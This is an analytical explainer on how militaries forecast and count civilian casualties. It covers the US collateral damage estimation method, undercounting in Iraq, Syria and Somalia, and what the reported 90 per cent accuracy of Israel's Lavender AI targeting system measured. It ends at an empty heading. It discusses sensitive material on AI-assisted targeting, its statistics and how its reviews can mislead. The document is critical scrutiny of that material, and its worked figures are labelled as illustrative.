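In Iran, the attackers wanted to know what their strikes had hit but could not get in to check. Israeli intelligence officers say that in Gaza their army stopped trying to find out. Their account appears in Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six officers who had served in the war.

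According to these officers, Israeli intelligence in earlier wars routinely checked after an assassination whether the commander was dead and how many civilians had died with him. After October 2023 the army kept this check for senior figures but, to save time, abolished it for the junior suspects whom Lavender marked. The officers told +972 Magazine that they did not know how many civilians each of these strikes killed, or even whether the suspect had died. One source had said in an earlier interview that the air force reported whether the building had blown up, "and that's it". Although the intended target was a man, the army assessed only what American doctrine calls physical damage, in this case to the house.

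Tracking software alerted an officer when a suspect entered his house, but the bomb might fall hours later, when he might no longer be there. Three of the sources knew of a strike on a family home when the intended target was not inside. Another described a man who was at home at eight in the evening but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at three in the morning. Two other families with children were in it. The army found out in these cases, but they don't show how often such failures happened, because officers who do not check will hear of them only by chance.

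The Israeli military disputes much of the investigation. In its reply, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says that before a strike, analysts independently verify each target and staff assess the expected civilian harm case by case. The only work it mentions after a strike is examining "exceptional incidents", which neither confirms nor denies that the army dropped routine checks on junior suspects. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their account without the army's records. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, so the practice may not have lasted as long as the investigation's wording suggests.

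+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a leaked Israeli intelligence database that, in May 2025, listed 7,330 operatives as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Most were junior, and a source who knew the database said each "certain" death was linked to a specific piece of intelligence. The army had therefore learned, or believed it had learned, that thousands of low-ranking men were dead. This is still compatible with the officers' account, since the information could have come months later from intercepts, death notices or troops on the ground. But evidence that a listed man is dead may not show which strike killed him, and it cannot show that the army was right to list him.

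### Why nobody looks

Many strikes go unchecked because the site is dangerous or hard to reach. An army often bombs a town from the air because it has no soldiers there, and few commanders would risk a patrol to identify bodies in a cellar. Remote checks are safer, but they take up the same aircraft and analysts that find new targets.

A faster pace of strikes makes this worse. US forces struck 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. If an analyst needed only half an hour to examine each one, that day's strikes would take at least 500 hours to assess, and the second day's results would already be arriving during that work. Software that finds targets faster does not by itself help analysts assess the damage faster.

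Militaries also have more reason to check a strike when the result affects what they do next. An air defence battery that survives can shoot down the next aircraft, so its attackers have a strong reason to check whether they hit it. Officers in Gaza reportedly regarded junior suspects as hardly worth an expensive bomb, and one told +972 Magazine that after any aborted strike there were "another 36,000 waiting". If a military would not strike a suspect a second time, none of its decisions depend on learning whether the first strike killed him. Checking might also reveal a mistake for which someone would be held accountable.

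A few hundred strikes, chosen at random and examined properly, would give a fair estimate of accuracy for thousands. But armed forces choose which strikes to examine by military importance. In Gaza that reportedly meant strikes on senior commanders, about whom intelligence officers tend to know the most beforehand. The success rate for those strikes would probably be higher than the rate for the junior men on the list, who were far more numerous.

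## How are civilian deaths forecast and counted?

Before a planned strike, staff forecast how many civilians it will harm. Somebody may count the actual casualties afterwards, and staff can test the forecast only against that count. A military that counts badly therefore cannot know how accurate its forecasts are.

### The American method, level by level

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes a method that American forces used in the war against Islamic State. Trained analysts work through up to five levels and stop at the first one that gives a "low" result. A classified revision has since replaced the 2015 document.

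At level one, the analyst confirms that colleagues have positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack. The analyst draws a hazard area around the target, wide enough to cover the effects of almost any conventional American weapon. If the area contains no homes, schools or other protected objects, and the target has no civilian use and would release nothing toxic, the estimate is low. Otherwise the analyst tries to shrink the area by allowing only guided weapons at level two and by choosing a particular warhead and fuse at level three. At these levels, the edge of the area is the distance at which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound.

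Level four assesses the risk to people indoors. The bomb must explode underground or inside the target building, so that the earth or the building absorbs the fragments, and the analyst considers how well the neighbouring buildings would withstand the blast. The standard at this level is less than 1 per cent structural damage to those buildings, because the method assumes that collapsing walls and debris are the main cause of injury indoors.

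Only at level five do analysts normally estimate a number of people. They get there when they cannot clear the hazard area of protected objects, or when the target also serves civilians. For each building affected, they calculate:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The number of people comes from a table for the country or region, with separate values for houses, schools, hospitals, shops and so on by day, by night and during special events. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for those indoors in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 for those indoors in the outer half.

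Suppose a two-storey block of flats, 50 feet by 30, stands near a target, and half of its floor area, 1,500 square feet, lies in the outer part of the hazard area. If the table lists eight people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 1.5 × 8 × 0.25, or three casualties. If the daytime figure is four people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate is 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to two. If displaced relatives have doubled the number of people sleeping in the flats, the night estimate should be six, but an analyst who relies on the table will still estimate three.

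The commander compares the estimate with a casualty limit in the rules of engagement. With a limit of two, the analyst in this example would mark the target "day attack only". If the estimate is above the limit at all hours, it goes to a higher authority. McNeal explains in *Guest Post*, on the legal site Lawfare, that planned strikes in Iraq around 2005 needed the defence secretary's approval if staff expected 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan around 2010, the threshold was one. The Pentagon dropped the formal limit from its doctrine in 2018, according to the trade publication Defense Daily.

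### What the forecast leaves out

The method does not account for weapons that malfunction, passers-by whom nobody could reasonably predict, or secondary explosions, such as from ammunition stored in the target. Forces don't have to use it for tank guns or the cannon on most aircraft. Troops with little time may make a quick verbal estimate instead, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "degraded mode". The Joint Chiefs also warn commanders never to present a level-five estimate as a precise casualty count.

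The largest omission is the possibility that staff have misidentified the target. The calculation assumes they have identified it correctly, although most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, according to a footnote in the instruction. The worksheet has a line for the target building only if the building also serves civilians, so a family living in a house wrongly listed as purely military adds nothing to the estimate unless staff know of human shields.

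These omissions account for many of the deaths in Iraq and Syria. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines confidential casualty assessments of strikes there between 2014 and 2018, which Khan obtained for The New York Times. The newspaper found that secondary explosions caused nearly a third of the casualties the military acknowledged, and half of the deaths and injuries at the sites its reporters visited. More than half of the cases the military accepted involved people who entered the area after a weapon's release, though these people made up only a tenth of the acknowledged casualties.

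Whether someone counts as a passer-by is also a judgement. In March 2016, staff reviewing a suspected chemical weapons site in Mosul saw ten children playing nearby, classified them as "transient" and concluded that bombing at night would reduce the danger to them. One person at the meeting objected that the children probably lived there, given local customs about where children may play. The strike went ahead, and the military later accepted that ten children had died. The New York Times found that 21 members of one family had died.

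Analysts can also adjust a strike plan until it produces the estimate a commander wants. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in a strike that Americans had planned. The forecast was zero civilian deaths, and the nearest civilian object on record was a shed. The explosives in the factory blew up, and as many as 70 civilians died. The planners did not know that displaced families had been living in the district. The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that his staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target" to make the estimate acceptable, and called this standard practice in the campaign. The method is meant to lead planners to choose changes that protect civilians, such as a smaller bomb. But when staff adjust a plan until the estimate falls below a limit, the risks missing from the formula remain, and a low estimate becomes weaker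 evidence that the strike is safe.

Staff sometimes changed the target's description as well. In early 2017, planners were about to hit a house in Iraq that they believed only Islamic State fighters used, when somebody spotted three children on the roof. By the next day, staff had added the children to the worksheet but reclassified the house as a weapons factory, which could justify more civilian harm. Reporters who later visited found that 12 civilians had died in the strike, and saw no sign of a military target at the point of impact.

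### McNeal's one per cent

*The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, by Pepperdine University law professor Gregory McNeal, is much more favourable to the method, reporting that less than 1 per cent of the pre-planned operations that followed it caused collateral damage. The research draws on interviews, training materials and official documents, some of them leaked. In the Lawfare post, McNeal says that the figure covers US Central Command and qualifies it with "assuming my statistics and description are accurate", but does not identify the records behind it.

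The military's standard of less than 10 per cent describes the risk to one person standing at the edge of the hazard area, while the figure of less than 1 per cent is a share of operations, so comparing the two doesn't show whether actual harm was lower than predicted. A strike can meet the 10 per cent standard and still kill a family in a passing car. To test the forecasts, McNeal would have needed the predicted and actual casualties for each strike.

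The figure also depends on complete records, because an operation counts towards the 1 per cent only if somebody recorded the harm. Suppose the files on 1,000 operations show civilian harm in eight. If staff learn of every operation that harms civilians, the true rate is 0.8 per cent, but the files would look the same if staff learned of only one in ten, and the true rate would then be 8 per cent, or 80 operations.

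McNeal's breakdown of causes has a similar weakness, because a reviewer who never learns who the dead were will have trouble recognising a case of mistaken identity. Failed positive identification accounts for 70 per cent of the incidents, weapons malfunction for 22 per cent and a deliberate decision to accept civilian harm for 8 per cent. In the later files from Iraq and Syria, The New York Times attributed only 4 per cent of the accepted cases to misidentification, compared with 17 per cent at the sites it visited. McNeal's categories may not match the newspaper's, since a "failed identification" could include failing to notice civilians beside a real fighter.

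### A house of ten in Gaza

Israeli officers described a much cruder forecast to +972 Magazine for its 2024 investigation of Lavender. For junior suspects' homes, they said, the army took the number of people registered there before the war and reduced it by the estimated share of the neighbourhood that had fled. If half had left, the software estimated that five people remained in a house of ten. To save time, they said, the army no longer watched the house to check how many people were inside. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

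The formula can be wrong for individual houses even if the estimate for the neighbourhood is perfect, because families tend to flee or stay together. If half of them leave, a house of ten may hold ten people or nobody, and the forecast of five is correct only as an average. Officers reportedly struck after tracking software showed that the suspect had come home, which makes it more likely that his family had stayed too. If so, the forecast would be too low for the houses that the army bombed.

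Displaced people make the error larger. If all ten residents have stayed and taken in two families of six, there are 22 people in the house, but the forecast is still five. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior suspect. With a forecast of five, the strike would have passed a limit that should have ruled it out.

In its reply to the investigation, the Israeli military disputes this account and says that staff assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, not by category, using a variety of methods and intelligence. The two accounts may overlap, because an officer who applies the same reduction to one house after another has, in a sense, assessed each of them. How often anyone checked who was inside matters more for accuracy, but the military gives no figure for that. To test the forecasts, an outsider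 would need the estimate for each strike and the names of the people killed at that address, not just Gaza's total death toll.

### How missing information becomes "non-credible"

In the American campaign against Islamic State, nobody was assigned to look routinely for civilian casualties after a strike. Crews filmed the aftermath to assess damage to the enemy, and staff usually considered civilians only if someone reported that they had been hurt. Strikes with no such report counted in the statistics as having hurt no civilians. Most of the reports on file came from the monitoring group Airwars, and the rest came from journalists, social media and sometimes the units themselves.

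When a report arrived, an officer searched the strike logs for a matching attack and, if there was one, looked for video and other records. The officer rated the report "credible" if it was more likely than not that the strike had caused civilian casualties. Otherwise the officer rated it "non-credible", whether there was good evidence that nobody was hurt or no evidence at all.

The files contain more than 200 credible assessments and about 1,100 non-credible ones. By Hathaway and Khan's count, officers rejected more than half of the non-credible reports because they could find no record of a strike in the area, and about a quarter because the reports lacked details such as a precise location. The first reason is strong only if the strike logs are reliable, and one officer wrote that the log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes". The military accepted that one strike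 in Mosul had killed eight civilians, but the logged coordinates for that strike were more than eight kilometres from the target, on the other side of the city.

Missing video had the same effect. After a report that 12 civilians had died in the Syrian town of al-Bab in February 2017, the reviewing officer found three strikes in the area but no footage or chat logs, and recommended closing the case. The public statement cited "insufficient information" without mentioning that the missing information was the military's own. Another officer, reviewing a strike in Mosul the same month, had a few seconds of film showing no casualties and was close to rejecting the report. He received the rest of the film only after repeated requests, and it showed civilians caught in the blast. He noted that without it he would have found the evidence insufficient.

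Like the planners, reviewers who do have video cannot see through a roof. In November 2016, a strike on a house that two fighters had tried to enter killed eight members of a family hiding inside. The coalition and its partners had advised residents to shelter at home, where aerial scans were least likely to reveal them. When the forecast and the later check both rely on aerial images, their agreement that no civilians were present is much weaker evidence than it seems.

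In all these files, Hathaway and Khan found one case in which military officials visited the site and another in which they interviewed survivors or witnesses. A former senior official told Khan that "you would almost never know" if the military had misjudged a target or a casualty estimate.

The Pentagon told Defense Daily that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. According to a comment quoted by Defense Daily, recalibration could correct the forecasts if they are systematically too low. But if the military records no death when it doesn't see one, an update based on its records will confirm the low forecasts instead of correcting them.

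### What reporters found on the ground

Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal made the first large check of this kind for *The Uncounted*, published in The New York Times Magazine in 2017. They examined 103 coalition air strikes in three areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had held, visiting the sites, interviewing residents and comparing what they learned with satellite images and official records. One in five of these strikes had killed at least one civilian. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The rate Khan and Gopal found was 31 times the official one.

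Some of the difference between the rates must come from location, because all three areas were places where people lived, while the official rate covers all of Iraq, including strikes far from any house. Location can hardly explain all of the difference, because the coalition had not acknowledged, or had wrongly rejected, several of the fatal strikes. For example, Khan and Gopal found that 18 civilians had died at an electricity substation in eastern Mosul. The military had dismissed the report because a witness's account of the timing and of an unexploded bomb did not match its records. It reversed that finding after the article appeared.

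The official rate in Iraq was about 0.6 per cent, which, like McNeal's figure, is "less than 1 per cent". The Iraqi survey shows that the rate on the ground can be far higher than a recorded rate below 1 per cent. It does not prove McNeal's figure wrong, because that figure comes from earlier operations.

The New York Times' study of 2021 combined the military's files with visits to more than 100 sites in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. In Iraq and Syria, reporters compared the files with what they found at about 60 incidents that the military had rated credible and three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. Where they could find the exact place and survivors to interview, they also checked death certificates, identity papers and hospital records. They verified a civilian toll nearly double the one the military had acknowledged. The files recorded dead or injured children in 27 per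 cent of the credible cases, while the reporters found them in 62 per cent of those they examined.

The 2017 figure of "thirty-one times" concerns how many strikes killed any civilians, while the 2021 figure of "nearly double" concerns how many casualties there were in particular incidents. A military could admit every fatal strike and still miss half the dead. After a June 2016 attack on a motorcyclist, the US military reported two injured and no deaths, while reporters found five dead and four injured, most of them in places that the camera could not show. The 2021 sites were not a random sample, because the reporters needed locations they could reach and witnesses they could find. Their count was cautious in one respect, since they left out the wives and children of Islamic State fighters, whose details were hard to verify.

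### Two totals for Somalia

American forces have carried out air strikes and raids in Somalia since 2007, mainly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Unlike in Mosul, reporters have rarely been able to visit the sites, so outsiders depend on local news, social media, photographs and contacts with relatives. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*, from early 2020, and Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, as of December 2025, give the military's and outsiders' totals of civilian deaths.

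| | Airwars | US military |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 71–139 | 2 |
| December 2025 | 91–167 | 5 |

The later Airwars estimate is between 18 and 33 times the official figure. It leaves out some of the alleged deaths, which total between 244 and 407, because Airwars includes an incident only if US forces have confirmed the harm, or if two or more credible sources report it and a US action nearby is likely or confirmed. Airwars keeps separate tallies for claims with a single source, claims in which several forces might be responsible, and claims it has discounted because the dead were probably fighters or someone else probably killed them. The estimate's range is wide because local reports often give different numbers of dead.

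The official total counts only the deaths that US Africa Command has confirmed, so it is a minimum. It can rise years after a strike. In April 2018, the command announced that a strike near El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that two of the dead were a woman and a child.

Between 2016 and 2019, the command assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya without interviewing any civilian witnesses, according to researchers cited by The Intercept. A spokesman said the command had no access to al-Shabaab's strongholds and could assess reports by other methods. The researchers, from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School, also reviewed 228 US investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2002 to 2015. Investigators had inspected the site in 16 per cent of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per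 cent.

### The military's replies

American commanders reply that monitors lack access to classified video and intelligence. General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition against Islamic State and later led Africa Command, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' claims were "often unsupported by fact" and helped Islamic State keep its hold on civilians. Commanders also point out that armed groups can influence what local people tell reporters.

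Classified evidence can settle whether a dead man was a civilian. An intercepted call in which he discusses laying a mine would be far better evidence than his cousin saying he was a farmer. Classified evidence can also show which country's aircraft dropped a bomb. Airwars reports that strikes are becoming harder to attribute in Somalia, where other foreign forces, including Turkey's, now work with the government. An outside monitor may well be wrong about an adult man killed in a remote area when there is no witness whom anyone can safely question.

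The argument is much weaker for people the cameras missed. Secret video of a collapsed house does not show who was inside, and in the al-Bab case there was no video. Intelligence may also include assumptions about who is a combatant. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa until 2017, told The Intercept that any man of military age seen with suspected al-Shabaab members in an area sympathetic to the group counted as a legitimate target. Access to the files would not correct such a label, because the label comes from the files.

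The concern about propaganda is also reasonable, particularly where al-Shabaab can punish people for what they say. Airwars requires a second source, but this helps only if the two sources are independent. It doesn't help if two news sites repeat the same village elder's account. But a biased source can still be right. In January 2018, a Somali outlet that Africa Command considered sympathetic to al-Shabaab reported that a raid by American-backed forces had killed five children and a teacher. The command's internal review rated the allegation credible, though it blamed al-Shabaab for using human shields and never acknowledged the deaths publicly.

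Militaries and monitors sometimes agree on how many people died but disagree on how many were civilians. After an American strike at Baghuz in Syria in 2019, Central Command counted 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead. It left another 60 dead unclassified, partly because women and children in Islamic State territory had sometimes taken up arms. The official figure is therefore four civilian deaths, while a monitor who presumes that unidentified people are civilians would report as many as 64, and neither figure shows how many of the 60 had fought.

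The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which grew out of a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, reportedly shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. The centre was meant to help commands investigate harm and learn from it, not to investigate every strike itself. With so few staff left, it is less likely that anyone will repair the logs, preserve the video or interview the witnesses needed for a reliable count.

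## What did the reported 90 per cent for Lavender measure?

Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, for an investigation published in 2024, that staff had reviewed a sample of the people Lavender marked as suspected militants and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The figure is therefore a positive predictive value, measured at one threshold about two weeks into the war. The Guardian published an article on the same day, but it relied on testimony from the same six officers, which +972's reporter had shared with it. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants.

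### Learning from known members

The fullest public description of the method comes from a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in February 2023 by the commander of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, who used the name "Col. Yoav". He described a system that finds dangerous people from a list of people already incriminated, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. The Jerusalem Post reported that staff start from known subgroups, work out their close circle of personal contacts, calculate relevant features, rank the results and choose thresholds. Feedback from intelligence officers then helps to improve the algorithm. The colonel said that these methods had helped to produce 200 targets during the Gaza war of May 2021. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, he also said that a search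 that once took hundreds of hours now took seconds.

He did not name Lavender. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that he was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology, and identifies the technique as positive unlabelled learning.

An ordinary classifier learns from two labelled sets of examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam and emails they have marked as genuine. In positive unlabelled learning, only one set has labels. Suppose that Gaza's 2.3 million residents include 30,000 members of armed groups and that Israeli intelligence knows 10,000 of them. The unlabelled set then contains the other 20,000 members and 2.27 million people who are not members. The software looks for features that are common among the known members and rare among everyone else, then gives high scores to unlabelled people who share them.

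Software trained in this way estimates how likely a person is to be on the known list, not how likely he is to be a member. Developers can correct for the difference if the known members are typical of all members. In the example, intelligence knows one member in three, so a man with a 30 per cent chance of being on the list has about a 90 per cent chance of being a member. But an intelligence service mostly knows the members it has looked for. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and most of the people Lavender marked were junior. Their phone habits may differ from those of the known members, such as rocket commanders.

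The unlabelled data also contains no confirmed non-members, so the software cannot learn from known examples of innocent people who resemble members. Gospel, the system that proposes buildings as targets, had the same gap. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes a review of Gospel's 2021 trial. The review found plenty of data on what analysts had judged to be targets but none on what they had rejected.

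The known list also had problems, according to a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender. He told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and on civil defence workers. He said this would cause mistakes even if one considered these employees fair targets. Their calls and contacts resemble those of ordinary civilians, so software that learns from them will pick out more ordinary civilians.

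War can also change what a feature indicates. Frequent changes of phone and address may have helped identify militants in 2021. By late October 2023, hundreds of thousands of people had fled their homes, and many were losing phones or lending them to relatives.

### A score is not a probability

Lavender reportedly gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. A score of 80 means an 80 per cent chance of being a militant only if about 80 of every 100 people with that score are militants. Developers call such scores calibrated, and they can confirm calibration only by checking people at each level of the scale against reliable evidence of whether they are militants.

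The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports a second percentage, saying that Israel routinely ran its AI systems with as little as 80 per cent confidence that a target was legitimate. That was the lowest confidence at which staff would accept a target, whereas the 90 per cent is what staff found when they reviewed people above the threshold. The two figures are compatible, since a list that includes some people at 80 per cent will also include others at 95.

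Officers chose the threshold. In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, the reporter Yuval Abraham calls the threshold arbitrary and says the army treated anyone above it as a member on statistical grounds.

### The check after two weeks

At the start of the war, officers used Lavender's lists only as an aid. About two weeks in, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. When the check gave an accuracy figure of 90 per cent, the army approved sweeping use of the lists. From then on, the officers say, they did not have to find out why the software had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

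Suppose the sample contained 300 people. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

or about three percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 87 to 93 per cent. With 200 people the range would be 86 to 94. If the sample was random, then, its size is no reason to distrust the figure.

The 90 per cent cannot be overall accuracy. A system that classified 90 per cent of 2.3 million people correctly would be wrong about 230,000 of them, several times the number Lavender marked.

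The check also could not have shown how many fighters Lavender missed, because the staff reviewed only people the system had marked. If the list held 20,000 names, 18,000 of them members, Lavender would have found 60 per cent of the 30,000 members supposed above, and its overall accuracy would have been 99.4 per cent. If the list held only 2,000 names, 1,800 of them members, the check would still have given 90 per cent, but Lavender would have found only 6 per cent of the members.

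It is less clear what counted as a correct answer. +972 Magazine first says that the staff tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but later says that the remaining 10 per cent "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". A policeman on the Hamas government's payroll is affiliated with Hamas but need not belong to its military wing. If the staff counted such policemen as correct, the share of marked people who belonged to the military wing was below 90 per cent. One of the officers asked whether an unpaid helper or a former member counts as an operative, and called the boundary vague.

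Affiliation and membership of the wing both differ somewhat from the legal test for whether a person may be attacked, and states disagree about that test. Human Rights Watch objects that Lavender's criteria come from an algorithm and have no basis in the laws of war, an objection that would stand even if Lavender identified affiliation perfectly. The organisation's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns more generally against substituting probabilities for legal assessment.

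### What the checkers may have looked at

The published testimony does not describe the evidence staff used to decide whether a marked person belonged to Hamas, and most of the figure's usefulness depends on that evidence.

"Manually checked" could mean very different amounts of work. Analysts who vetted recommendations from Lavender and Gospel during the war spent between three minutes and five hours on each, according to an investigation The Washington Post published in late 2024. At those rates, checking 300 cases would take between 15 and 1,500 hours.

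The checkers may also have relied on the same information as the software. Suppose Lavender marks a man partly because he shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant, and an analyst sees the group in his file and confirms that he is a militant. The analyst has only repeated the software's inference. If the group was for a football team, both are wrong, but the check still counts as a success.

This kind of overlap could have happened without anyone noticing. Former senior officials told The Washington Post that intelligence reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from a human analyst or an algorithm. One doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew. A checker who relied on similar material could have counted one algorithm's output as independent confirmation of another's.

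Since Israel had not been tracking junior operatives, it is also unclear where independent evidence about several hundred of them would have come from within two weeks. Once the software had produced a name, analysts could have checked old, unread intercepts or asked an informant. Before the war, they needed at least two independent sources to add someone to the army's target bank. If the checkers held the sample to that standard, 90 per cent would be a meaningful result, though even two good sources can be wrong about a man's present role.

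It is also unknown how the staff handled people whose membership they could not determine. If they reached a verdict on 200 of 300 people and confirmed 180 as members, they could report 90 per cent. The true share among all 300 could be as low as 60 per cent, if none of the unresolved 100 were members, or as high as 93 per cent, if all of them were.

The staff presumably knew that Lavender had marked everyone in the sample, and people who expect to find a militant tend to read an ambiguous file as evidence of one. A better design would have mixed in people whom the system had not marked, without telling the staff which were which. It would also have shown roughly how often the staff "confirmed" people chosen at random.

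The testimony supports the claim that intelligence staff who reviewed people marked by Lavender agreed with the system about nine times in ten. How far that figure could be from the true share of members depends on how often the staff were wrong, and in which direction. None of this shows that 90 per cent was too high. Careful staff with weak files might have rejected real members for lack of proof, in which case the true share was higher.

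### From a marked man to a bombed house

Even if the checkers judged everyone on the list correctly, their figure measured only the list's accuracy. To kill a listed man, the army also had to track the right phone and bomb a house while he was in it.

According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when an operative had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and the army then bombed that person at home with his family. Human Rights Watch says that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person, especially in a war, when people change numbers and devices in a hurry. It adds that neither phone-mast triangulation nor GPS data is accurate enough on its own for a precision strike. Even with the right phone, the location could be out of date, because hours could pass between the alert that a man had come home and the bombing.

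The rates below are invented, because nobody has published real ones. They show what happens to 1,000 strikes when each step works most of the time.

| Step | Share that succeed | Strikes still on course |
|---|---|---|
| The marked man is affiliated with Hamas | 90% | 900 |
| The phone that staff follow is still his | 90% | 810 |
| He is in the house when the bomb falls | 80% | 648 |

The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 per cent. More than a third of the strikes would therefore hit no affiliated man, although no single step fails more than one time in five.

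Multiplying the rates is correct only if each one applies to the cases that got through the previous step. Suppose instead that 10, 10 and 20 per cent are the failure rates across all 1,000 strikes. Then 60 per cent of the strikes succeed if the failures never coincide, and 80 per cent succeed if they coincide as often as possible. Some overlap is likely, because a borrowed phone could also have caused Lavender to mark the wrong man, and a careful checker would already have counted him among the 10 per cent. But experienced fighters may be the most likely to swap phones and sleep somewhere else, so the later steps may fail more often for real fighters than for men marked by mistake.

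Human review could have pushed the figure up. Suppose 90 of every 100 marked people are affiliated, and analysts reject five of the ten wrong names and none of the right ones. The share of right names among those remaining rises to about 95 per cent. According to The Washington Post, a Lavender prediction originally needed two pieces of human intelligence to back it up, but the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the newspaper that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration.

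The +972 officers describe an even less thorough check. For junior suspects, they say, they only had to make sure that the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, typically listening to a voice. This check could not catch men marked by mistake. If two of the ten wrong names in every 100 were women, removing them would raise the share of right names from 90 to about 92 per cent.

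### Why 10 per cent of 37,000 is not a count of errors

Four of the officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people. Many readers have applied the 10 per cent error rate to this figure, which gives 3,700 people. A post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, for instance, infers that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas.

The 90 per cent and the 37,000 may refer to different lists. B. gave 37,000 as the peak and said that the total changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". He said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets. When officers defined an operative more broadly, the software returned civil defence staff and police officers. The sample came from the list as it stood about two weeks into the war, and nobody has said how long that list was.

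Lowering a threshold adds the people about whom the software is least sure. The bands below are invented.

| Score | People | Affiliated | Share affiliated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 10,000 | 9,600 | 96% |
| 80–89 | 10,000 | 8,400 | 84% |
| 70–79 | 17,000 | 10,200 | 60% |

With the threshold at 80, the list has 20,000 names, and 90 per cent of a sample from it would be correct. Lowering the threshold to 70 lengthens the list to 37,000 names, but only 76 per cent of them are correct and 8,800 are wrong. Anyone who applied the shorter list's 10 per cent error rate to the longer list would expect 3,700 errors, less than half the actual number.

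If the staff drew their sample from the peak list, 3,700 is a reasonable central estimate of the wrong names on it, with a range of about 2,500 to 5,000 from sampling error alone. Those would be people the checkers judged unaffiliated. The list would contain more civilians than that if the checkers counted policemen and clerks as correct identifications.

The figure would still not be a count of people killed by mistake, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and the people it attacked were not a random selection from it. One officer said that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The army may also have found it easier to reach a clerk who slept at home every night than a fighter in a tunnel. If so, people listed by mistake would make up a larger share of those attacked than of the list.

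The testimony also conflicts on how long the bombing of junior suspects lasted. One officer said it took place only in the first week or two, which would mean it was nearly over when the sample check led to the sweeping approval. Another said the army did not extend its tracking to everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. In the podcast, Abraham says that for many months the only check was confirming a target's sex. The officers may have served in different units, or may be describing different stages of the same policy. Until someone reconciles these accounts, the number of strikes the 90 per cent might apply to can't be estimated even to within a factor of ten.

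### The military's denials and its claim of greater accuracy

In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.

The military's denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which one of its own commanders described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. It also conflicts with The Washington Post's reporting, in which three people familiar with Israeli systems described Lavender's scores. The military may be distinguishing finely between software that identifies operatives and software that suggests people for an analyst to identify. Col. Yoav made a similar distinction when he said that "people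 of flesh and blood" make the decisions.

The military's assurance that analysts independently verify each target is more plausible as a description of the rules. The witnesses dispute whether officers followed them. If they did, Lavender's 90 per cent measures only the accuracy of a preliminary list, and the figure that matters is the share of analyst-approved targets who were correctly identified. The military has not published that share either.

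Later in 2024 the IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". This claim could be true even if Lavender was often wrong, because it compares analysts with the software to analysts without it. An analyst who can see all the intelligence on a man in one place may well notice a mistake that would otherwise stay hidden in another unit's files.

To support this claim, the military would need one error rate for targets chosen by the old method and another for those chosen with the new tools, both scored against the same kind of evidence. The statement gives neither rate. The targets would also have to be comparable, but in earlier wars intelligence staff spent a long time building a case against a few dozen senior commanders, who were easier to identify than thousands of junior men. RUSI judged in its commentary that Israel's use of AI had been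 more about speed than accuracy. A yearbook article from IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, lists a high tolerance for model error and a low threshold for targeting among critics' concerns.

### Officers for and against the statistics

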